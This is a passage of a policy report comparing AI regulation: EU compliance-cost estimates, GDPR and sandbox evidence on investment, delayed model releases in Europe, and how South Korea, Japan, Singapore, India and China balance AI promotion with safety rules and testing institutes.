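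Mandatory guardrails affect two industries that the debate often treats as one. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars training frontier models. Thousands of others build products on those models, such as software that ranks job applicants. Testing duties for frontier models fall on the first group and affect the second mainly if they delay a model's release or keep it off the local market. Duties for high-risk uses fall mostly on the second group. A country with no frontier developer therefore has little to lose from frontier rules except access to foreign models.

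### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates for high-risk systems come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission in 2020. The study put the cost of compliance at 17% of spending on an AI system for a company that was not already doing anything the law required.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation used that figure to argue that the AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that the center had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already met some of the requirements.

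If companies spend €100 billion on AI, a 17% compliance cost would come to €17 billion if it applied to all of that spending and €1.7 billion if it applied to a tenth, before subtracting the cost of anything companies already do. The total depends mainly on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, but one study found that nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought their products were covered, according to an opinion piece from the FII Institute, a Saudi-backed foundation. At that share, the cost would be about €5.6 billion. If the start-ups were wrong, some may be paying lawyers to prepare for duties they don't have, which clearer guidance could prevent.

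The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the written procedures a company uses to control its work. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Ben Mueller's paper for the center included this cost. Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is probably true of a medical device maker but not of a two-year-old company selling recruitment software. If the recruitment company had €2 million in annual revenue, setting up the system would cost 10% to 17% of that.

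Industry groups give higher figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an advocacy article, cites the German AI Association's 2025 estimate of €300,000 a year, of which more than €200,000 is for certification. But most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, so many would not have to buy a certificate. Nobody has measured the real cost, because the duties do not start until December 2027.

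The burden looks much lighter for frontier developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of testing and documenting a general-purpose model under the strictest text then under negotiation. It assumed a company would need five more staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and would pay for an outside evaluation.

| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
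|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows more than thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. This supports the claim that fixed costs favour large firms, although even the smallest model costs far more than a typical start-up could afford. The Future Society campaigns for stronger regulation, and it made these estimates before any standard or code of practice existed. The estimates also leave out the cost of delay. If a developer expects €1 billion a year in European sales, waiting 30 days for a test result postpones about €82 million of revenue, nearly 60 times the largest compliance cost in the table.

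### Europe's data protection law and venture capital

Researchers have had longer to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data, wherever the companies are based, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compared venture deals in Europe with those in the United States and elsewhere. After the GDPR took effect, European technology companies made fewer deals and raised less money, and new companies and those that relied on data did worst. ITIF (2018), a think tank critical of the law, publicised an early version's finding of 18% fewer deals and 40% less money per deal than past trends would predict.

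Later work suggests a narrower effect. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 deals in 24 EU countries and the United States from 2014 to 2019. Deals in Europe led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated that Europe lost about $1.6 billion a year in American investment. They found no statistically significant fall in deals by European investors, and the fall in American-led deals eased over time. Part of that fall came from Americans joining European investors more often instead of leading deals themselves.

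The researchers have since revised the study to address the objection that European venture capital might have weakened in 2018 for other reasons. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares data-heavy industries with industries that use little data, in Europe and the United States. A general European slump should affect both kinds of industry, whereas the GDPR should mainly affect the data-heavy ones. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in data-heavy European industries, relative to the others.

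This is good evidence that a broad digital law can deter foreign investors, at least for a while. It applies best to start-ups that build AI products using personal data, since they face the same law and depend on the same investors. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). A frontier developer's funding therefore depends on a few investors, and an average over thousands of small deals can't predict their decisions. A duty to test whether a model can help with weapons also does not restrict a company's source of income the way limits on personal data can.

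### Did the GDPR kill a third of apps?

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2%. Apps that would have become popular were lost nearly as often as failures, because developers cannot easily tell in advance which will succeed. Using an economic model of the market, the researchers estimated that the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by 32%.

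Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. The company announced minimum technical requirements in December 2017 and then began its first large purge of outdated apps. The number of apps in Google's store started falling almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

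Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that unaffected apps were hard to find for comparison, because the GDPR covers any app with European users. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built. The survey included only developers who stayed in business, so it may understate the effect. The law very likely had some effect, but Google's purge makes it hard to attribute a third of all exits to it.

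The lesson for AI concerns very small products. Neither an app nor an AI tool that earns €5,000 a year can pay for a lawyer. However, the AI Act's costly duties apply only to certain uses, and none of the lost apps resembled a frontier model.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared applications at the European Patent Office before and after the GDPR. Applications for privacy technology grew by 22.6% from the EU and 47.4% from the United States. When they counted only patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they treat as a sign of quality, EU growth was higher, at 70.9% against 44.2% for the United States. That filter may measure international cooperation as much as quality, but the result fits the idea that companies dropped their least valuable work first.

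### What happened to firms in Britain's financial sandbox

Regulators can use a sandbox to test the opposing argument, that firms do better when they know what the law requires. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology companies in 2015. A firm tries its product on a limited number of customers for six months, while a case officer helps it understand the rules and apply for permission to operate. By July 2019, the regulator had accepted 118 of 375 applicants.

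Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over the next two years, the earlier entrants raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital increased by half. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same figure. About 75% of sandbox firms were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60% of the similar firms.

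The regulator chose firms that offered a genuine innovation, so they may already have been better businesses. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem because both groups passed the same selection, but a firm might still apply just when its prospects improve. The pattern of results makes the regulator's help a plausible cause. Young and small firms gained most, and fundraising increased most from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a company. Firms whose chief executive already had a background in financial law gained less.

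An AI start-up in medicine or lending is in a similar position to these firms, because investors cannot easily judge its product and its founders may not understand the rules. But a frontier developer has its own lawyers and plenty of attention from investors. The sandbox study also doesn't show that relaxing rules attracts money, because the firms were closely supervised and had to learn rules that had not been loosened.

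Europe cannot yet repeat the study for AI. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from such schemes, notes that the deadline for EU countries to set up AI sandboxes is now 2 August 2027. Its pilots, with a bank and a start-up, were meant to show how the learning process works and did not measure investment.

### Have AI rules delayed models or reduced investment?

The most direct evidence concerns access to models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of the releases came later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7% in Britain. Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, including about 26% of its releases in the EU.

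The researchers used public sources to judge the main reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases they found. They attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. Britain has similar data protection laws, so they think the EU's higher rate probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower guidance. If so, a government could reduce delays by explaining its law sooner, without changing it.

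GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI also found no delayed or withheld releases of publicly available models in the first five months of 2026. The American export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline that June therefore interrupted European access more than any European rule had that year.

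Most of the delays did not deprive Europe of the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late while it ranked first, although software developers could use it from the start. GovAI researcher John Lidiard said policymakers should still consider delay when they write AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

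Surveys of companies suggest a larger effect. The FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported launch delays, and a third had removed features to comply with the law. GovAI counted releases, while the survey counted companies, so a company that delayed one product in ten would count the same as one that delayed all ten. Managers may also blame a law for a delay that had several causes.

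Investment totals are also a poor guide. In 2025, IT infrastructure appeared to take 65% of European AI venture capital, but *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* found that most of this came from a single combination of investor and country. In the EU's 27 member states, the share was 27.8% and investment had not risen above its 2021 level. That peak came before the AI Act became law, but interest rates and many other things have also changed since then, so the figures cannot show the Act's effect.

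Tomić and Dragičević conclude that no recent EU regulation suppressed innovation, and that rules combined with public funding encouraged it. Their evidence on AI is too thin to support that conclusion. They found that AI patent applications from the EU were 97.9% higher in 2021 than their 2016–20 average, while American applications were 78.6% higher. But the Commission only proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it did not bind companies until years later. Frontier developers also compete through computing power and trade secrets, which patent counts don't measure.

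A comparison of 33 countries helps explain why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States does. Strictness of regulation explained about 2% of the gap, with a margin of error that includes zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each explained a third or more, with some overlap. The measure of strictness covers product markets in general, so it may miss the effects of digital law. Still, repealing AI rules would leave the larger causes of the gap in place.

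*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF paper, examined how investors reacted to the Commission's proposal in April 2021. Shares did better in companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster growth in AI hiring. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU regulation helps a company cope with a new law. This is consistent with the supporters' claim that rules need not frighten investors, and also with the opponents' claim that rules give established companies an advantage over newcomers.

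The sandbox study supports the case for legal certainty, but the idea that AI rules make customers trust AI more and therefore use it more still rests mostly on argument, because none of these studies tests it. Janßen and colleagues found that apps collected less personal data after the GDPR, partly continuing an earlier trend, and that newer apps had more users on average. But they attributed the extra users to higher development costs, which left only the more promising apps worth launching.

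### How exemptions move the cost

Legislators can spare some companies the cost of a rule, but the cost may then fall on others.

A compute threshold spares companies that build on other people's models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few start-ups come close to using that much. But if the threshold is so high that the original developer is exempt too, its customers have to find the model's faults themselves. If 500 companies each spent €20,000 testing the same model for the same weakness, they would spend €10 million in total, ten times what The Future Society expected one developer to spend on a model at the EU's threshold. An institute that published its test results would save them some of that money.

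Relief for small firms can discourage them from growing. The original AI Act offered a simplified quality management system only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. A nine-person company that hired one more person could therefore face a bill of up to €330,000. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed extending this relief to all small and medium-sized firms, which would raise the limit to 250 employees. A company of that size can absorb the cost more easily.

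The Commission also proposed simpler documentation and lighter penalties for somewhat larger companies, according to the Council of the EU. Eunews (2025) reports an expected saving of at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's (2025) much larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, covers its whole package of changes to digital law.

A small company can still do widespread harm, since nine people can sell software that ranks a million job applicants. Exempting the company from paperwork may be sensible, but exempting it from testing would leave the applicants to suffer from the software's mistakes.

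Grace periods help companies already in the market. A high-risk system that a private company sells before the Act's duties begin is generally exempt from them until its maker significantly changes the design. A recruitment firm with an old product could keep selling it in 2028, while a new competitor would have to comply from its first sale. The older firm also has a reason to put off improvements. A fixed end date for the exemption would reduce both problems.

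The research exemption mainly helps developers and universities. Without it, a doctoral student might need a compliance officer. But when an experiment harms someone outside the laboratory, as in the Hugging Face break-in, the victim may have to bear the loss. A legislature could exempt ordinary research while still requiring tests of hacking agents to be securely isolated.

### What governments spend on promotion

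Governments also promote AI directly, and Japan and South Korea have written promotion into their AI laws. Europe's largest announced effort is InvestAI. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the European Commission launched it in February 2025 to "mobilise" €200 billion. Only €50 billion of that was to be public money, some of it from existing programmes. The plan includes gigafactories, very large computing centres that public bodies and companies would jointly finance. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua.

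| Programme | Announced sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, EU | €200 billion, public and private | AI investment, including computing |
| Planned gigafactories, EU | About €30 billion | Seven computing centres |
| Chips Act, EU | €43 billion, public and private | Semiconductor research and production |
| Horizon Europe's digital and industry programme | About €15.3 billion | Research |
| Canada's computing strategy | C$2 billion | Public and private computing capacity |

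These sums overlap and cover different periods, so adding them up would be misleading. They also help different companies. A gigafactory is most useful to a company that trains large models, which few European companies do. A start-up that pays to use an existing model may gain more from customers, sandboxes or cheaper legal advice.

Tax relief receives less attention. A July 2025 law lets American companies deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they spend the money, instead of over five years. A profitable developer that spends $1 billion on research can cut that year's federal tax by up to $210 million, compared with $21 million before. Most of the benefit comes from timing, because the old rule allowed the remaining deductions in later years, and an unprofitable company gains nothing at first.

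Copyright rules can also subsidize developers, at the expense of authors and publishers rather than taxpayers. EU law allows developers to copy works they can lawfully access for data analysis, unless the owner has opted out. The copyright policy that the AI Act requires must respect those opt-outs. American law has no specific exception for AI training, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), so courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use", and they have disagreed. The European rule gives developers more certainty but less material. An American developer may be able to use everything, or may lose in court after training the model.

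### Does the money come with safety conditions?

Safety conditions on this money are rare. The American research deduction is the same whether or not a developer tests its models. InvestAI's launch announcement set no safety test for models trained with its money, though any developer that sells a model in the EU must obey the AI Act. Horizon Europe asks applicants who develop AI to explain how they will make it robust, but a promise in a grant application is much weaker than a test of the finished model. Canada announced C$2 billion for computing together with C$50 million for its AI safety institute, but did not require developers who use the computers to have their models tested by the institute.

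Subsidies can carry strict conditions. Under the American CHIPS Act of 2022, chipmakers that accept federal grants may not significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years. A government could offer public computing only to developers that report serious incidents during training and let its institute test a large model before release.

The cost of testing would not be a serious obstacle. Seven gigafactories for €30 billion would cost about €4.3 billion each, roughly 3,000 times The Future Society's estimate for testing and documenting the largest model in its analysis. But developers can rent computers elsewhere. A developer that saves €5 million by using a public centre will probably accept €1 million in testing costs, while one that saves €500,000 will avoid the test by using a commercial provider. The condition would therefore apply to the developers that depend most on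 public help, and a government that also wanted to test the richest ones would need a binding rule.

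## How do Asian governments combine promotion of AI with control?

South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and China all spend public money on AI, and each has at least one body that tests models or studies their risks. They regulate companies differently. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, groups South Korea with the EU because its main AI law applies one set of rules across the economy. The other four mostly adapt existing laws or write rules for particular uses, but they vary widely in strictness. A Chinese company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public, while Japan's AI law has no penalties.

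### South Korea puts both aims in one law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purposes include protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the act's articles (2026), 17 are on developing technology and industry and six are on companies' duties. The promotional articles cover topics such as training data, start-ups, data centres and help for small firms. The government also promised to open public research and test facilities to companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Implementation of the AI Basic Act*.

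Transparency is the duty that affects most companies. A company that offers generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that they will be dealing with AI, and must label images, video and audio that people could mistake for real. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains that an on-screen notice may be enough inside an app, but a downloadable clip needs a clearer label.

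The act calls an AI system "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in one of ten listed areas or one added by government decree. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and lending, school assessment, and decisions by public bodies. Operators must manage the system's risks, explain its results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that operators need only "make efforts" to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

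A separate duty requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses, but only if they also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met these criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Outside estimates had already put a few American models above 10²⁶ operations, so the other criteria presumably excluded them. The part of the act closest to an AI safety institute's work may therefore have applied to no developers at first.

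The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The science ministry can fine a company for failing to give users advance notice, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains. For most other breaches, it must first order the company to comply and can fine it only if it ignores the order. One of the thresholds at which a foreign supplier must appoint a Korean representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won. A company with that revenue takes in 30 million won in about 16 minutes, so an order to suspend a service would hurt it much more than the fine.

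For at least the first year, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining companies, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The ministry's documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

Article 12 of South Korea's AI law gives the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which its British and American counterparts lack. The article lets the science minister run an institute to study risks and develop evaluation methods, but the institute cannot demand access to a company's model. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urges parliament to amend the article so that the institute can test systems already in use, and recommends dropping the law's compute threshold. For now, the institute helps companies comply by supplying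 some of the experts at the law's help desk, where consultations are confidential (MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026)).

### Confusion in the Korean law's first year

The help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about the meaning of "high-impact", together about 71% of the total.

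The ministry's labelling guidelines let a company use an invisible watermark if it also tells people at least once, in writing or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this notice defeats the purpose of an invisible mark. Labelling also causes trouble because the act puts the duty on the company offering the service, although the developer of the underlying model may be better able to build in a watermark. A parliamentary committee is considering an amendment that would divide the work between them.

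The scope of "high-impact" is a harder problem. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won describes a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The act applies to companies that "provide" AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang says the wording leaves room for this reading, but does not say the reading is correct. Applicants who don't know that AI assessed them are less likely to challenge the result.

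Park traces part of the problem to the ministry's decision to soften the act through detailed rules instead of asking parliament to amend it. The act was originally meant to protect "affected persons", such as loan applicants. Under the ministry's rules, the duties mainly protect "users", who include the businesses that buy AI systems. If a bank buys its loan software, the software company owes duties to the bank, which may have more control over how the system works in practice. The ministry partly funded Park's study. The presidential council on AI strategy has since called for amendments to the act.

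In a survey of 101 start-ups before South Korea's AI law took effect, only 2% said they had a plan and were carrying it out. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports, apparently from the same survey, that 98% did not feel ready. Those findings are not quite the same, since a company without a plan may simply think the law won't affect it.

Civil society groups object that the act does too little for people harmed by AI. Lee gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which turned ordinary photos into sexual images in January 2026. The act would require a label on such an image and could lead to a small fine, but it would not help the person in the picture. South Korea punishes the makers of sexual deepfakes under a different law. Chung Jun-hwa, a parliamentary researcher, said at the same seminar as Kang that the act also doesn't adequately settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage.

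The grace period could end before companies know what the rules mean. The ministry hopes to revise its guidelines on high-impact AI by January 2027 but may take until the middle of the year (서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026)). If fines became possible in January and the new guidelines came out in June, companies would spend five months complying with criteria that officials were already replacing. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a longer grace period for this reason, according to the *Electronic Times* (2026). The newspaper reported a day later that a ministry study group had drafted reforms to tidy up the act's terms and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum.

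With fines suspended, the first year cannot show whether the act makes AI safer. But enquiries to the help desk show that a law can be confusing even when its penalties are tiny, which gives some support to the view that companies need clear rules more than weak ones.

The South Korean government continues to favour growth. Since 21 July 2026, amendments described by the newspaper *Edaily* (2026) have required public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. The government also announced a technology fund of 763 billion won (about $500 million) and 8.6 trillion won for research on strategic technologies, though not all of that is for AI.

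In November the presidential council decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws before proposing new ones on AI. Legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The council allowed exceptions for national security, which the act does not cover, and for urgent threats to life or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. It also created task forces on superintelligence and on combining Korean models with Korean chips. The superintelligence group has until June 2027 to identify ten additions to the national AI plan.

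### Japan relies on cooperation and publicity

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in mid-2025 and took full effect that September. It set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025. Park calls the law a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms.

Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no fine for refusing. If misuse of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give companies guidance or advice. Officials have said they could also publicly name a company that behaved badly. A well-known company may fear this publicity more than a $20,000 fine, but it would do little to deter an anonymous app maker that can reopen under another name.

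Ministers have mainly made requests under this approach. In October 2025 they asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyright after its video generator, Sora 2, produced clips resembling popular anime characters. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, suggested that the government could use the new act if voluntary steps failed. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office investigated sexual images generated by Grok and asked X, the social network that offers the chatbot, to make immediate improvements.

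Both companies changed their products, but neither case shows that Japanese pressure works by itself. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control, and Hollywood studios were complaining too. X announced restrictions on Grok that same week, while several other governments were investigating it. A company that only Japan had criticised would be a better test.

Japan can still enforce its existing laws on copyright, defamation, personal data and product safety. Copyright law also promotes AI, because since 2019 it has generally allowed developers to copy works for data analysis without the owner's permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The government has also promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors combined by the financial year 2030, including financial guarantees as well as grants.

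Japan's AI Safety Institute supplies technical detail that the act leaves out. In 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It compared Japan's guidelines for businesses with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to show companies that follow one what the other would add. It has also released an evaluation tool that anyone can use. Its small staff would struggle to examine every major model, and it has no legal right to do so.

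### Singapore tests products but regulates narrow harms

Singapore has no general AI law. Its AI strategy calls for measures that fit the risk, contrasting AI that improves a video game with AI that helps managers choose job candidates. The government has published voluntary frameworks since 2019, adding one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026.

Companies in Singapore can check their AI systems with AI Verify, a toolkit that the government introduced in 2022 and made open source a year later. A company answers questions about how it manages a system and runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. A lender, for instance, can compare how often its model wrongly rejects men and women, and then decide whether the difference is acceptable. The toolkit produces a report but does not certify the system. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language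 models.

In 2025 Singapore tried to create a market for outside testing of AI. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The testers examined working applications, not just models, because a model that performs well on a general benchmark may still give wrong answers when a hospital connects it to patient records. Participants often had to create suitable test data. They also found that they needed to check the steps inside an application, because it can reach a correct answer through a faulty process. Singapore continued the work that July as a standing sandbox for AI testing.

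The pilot shows that companies will let outsiders test their products when testing carries no penalties and may help them win customers. But the participants volunteered, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the companies most likely to cut corners would behave. It also did not test frontier models for abilities such as designing weapons.

Singapore's binding rules cover specific harms. During an election, nobody may publish digitally manipulated content that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. Officials can order its removal, and a social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, about 38 times the maximum under South Korea's AI act. Another law, passed in November 2025, created a public commission to help victims of online abuse, including deepfakes such as fake sexual images. South Korea's AI act does not provide for such a body.

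Singapore's AI Safety Institute mainly does research. It has led other institutes in joint tests of how models and agents behave in different languages. These tests are useful because safeguards that developers build and check in English may work less well in Malay or Tamil. The government committed S$1 billion to computing, skills and industry over five years from 2024. Singapore's copyright law lets developers copy material for data analysis if they have lawful access to it, even when a contract forbids the copying.

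### India asks existing regulators to act

In March 2024 India's technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The episode helps explain why the ministry was cautious in the guidelines it published on 5 November 2025.

The guidelines, as quoted by Park, conclude that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". Existing laws on technology, data protection, consumers and crime can deal with present risks if authorities enforce them promptly and consistently. Regulators for areas such as banking and health are to oversee AI in their own fields. The guidelines also propose a group of officials to coordinate policy and an expert committee to advise it.

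India still makes binding rules under its older laws. In February 2026 the ministry required platforms to label realistic AI-generated media and generally gave them three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The shorter deadline may limit the spread of a fake video, but it leaves platforms little time to check whether an order is justified, which gives them a reason to remove lawful posts too.

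India's AI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office sets priorities while universities and other partners do the research. Early projects supported by the national AI programme covered topics such as bias, deepfake detection and making a model forget part of its training data. The structure lets India use existing specialists without recruiting them into the civil service. But it makes testing unreleased frontier models harder, because this requires secure computers and a team that developers trust with their secrets, which are difficult to provide across many campuses.

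The institute has published less evaluation work than its British counterpart, so it is too early to judge the approach by its results. The guidelines are only a year old, and nobody has yet shown that India's sector regulators have the expertise to carry them out.

India has moved faster on promotion than on control. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years. It rents more than 38,000 specialised processors to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour. So far the government has prioritised building Indian models that work in Indian languages over setting safety conditions for the developers it supports.

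### China requires approval before public release

China has the oldest and most demanding binding rules of the five. According to Park's list, China introduced them one technology at a time. Rules took effect for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes and similar media in January 2023, generative AI in August 2023, and labelling in September 2025.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually assess its security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the technical requirements that officials apply, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions. It then runs three checks:

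- The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions.
- It must refuse at least 95% of questions it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of questions it should answer.

The limit on unnecessary refusals combines control with promotion, because a company cannot pass by making its chatbot useless. The test is still a fairly weak safeguard against rare but serious harm. A model that just passes may answer one in 20 forbidden questions, or 50,000 out of a million. Many of the questions concern political content, so passing partly shows that a model follows the government's censorship rules.

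Officials call the procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence because the regulator can test the model and tell the company to improve it. By the end of 2025, the regulator had cleared more than 700 services. A company that builds an app on an approved model goes through a simpler registration. Research and services that the public cannot use are exempt, so a laboratory can develop a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

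After release, the company must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and flag suspected AI-generated content to users. Penalties come from several older laws. Since January 2026, serious breaches of the Cybersecurity Law have carried fines of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and data protection law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The regulator can also remove a product. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products, many of them apps that had skipped the filing or made it easy to fake people's faces and voices.

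Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built internationally competitive models under these rules, which is evidence that requiring approval before release need not cripple an industry. But China also has a huge home market closed to many foreign rivals, and the state supports developers. In January 2025 it created an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, and in August its "AI Plus" plan set targets for AI use across the economy. Nobody can tell how much further the industry would have advanced without the filing system, or how many small companies it deterred.

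China has a network of safety bodies instead of one national institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country abroad and brings together universities, state research institutes and laboratories. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both develops and tests models, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Little is known about the advice members give the government in private, so outsiders cannot easily judge the network's influence.

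Some of its members favour tests quite different from those in the filing system. The World Internet Conference report that the Beijing institute helped lead recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It defines frontier AI by a model's capabilities, without a compute threshold. The report does not represent the government's position, but it shows that Chinese specialists are discussing the same dangers as their British and American counterparts.

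On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such rules could cover training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out. The agency did not promise a single AI law, and Park thought one unlikely earlier in the year. The government has not yet published a text, so the announcement shows only that it wants to act sooner.

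### The same model in five countries

Suppose a company offers a model that can make convincing fake videos and help a novice grow a dangerous virus. All five governments could respond to the videos. China, India and South Korea would require labels. Singapore could order the removal of a fake election video, and Japan could investigate and ask the company to change its product.

In the virus case, China's filing test might catch an answer about weapons, but it was not designed to measure how much a model helps an attacker. South Korea's duty for very large models is closer to what is needed, but the company might fall below one of the thresholds. No AI-specific law in the other three countries would require a test for this ability before release, and the safety institute could not demand access to the model on its own authority in any of the five.

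| | Binding duties | Maximum penalty | Institute's role | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Notice and labels; risk management for high-impact and very large AI systems | 30 million won; suspension orders | Research, evaluation methods, help for companies | Technology funds, training data, public purchasing |
| Japan | Cooperation with government measures | None in the AI act | Guides, testing tools | More than ¥10 trillion for AI and chips; copyright exception |
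| Singapore | Narrow rules, such as those on election deepfakes | S$1 million for a platform that disobeys an election order | Research, joint tests | S$1 billion over five years; copyright exception |
| India | Labels and fast removal by platforms; existing sector laws | Loss of a platform's legal protection; other penalties vary by law | Research through universities and other partners | $1.25 billion programme; cheap computing |
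| China | Security assessment, filing and labels | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for data breaches; removal of products | Network for research, testing and diplomacy | 60 billion yuan fund; "AI Plus" plan |

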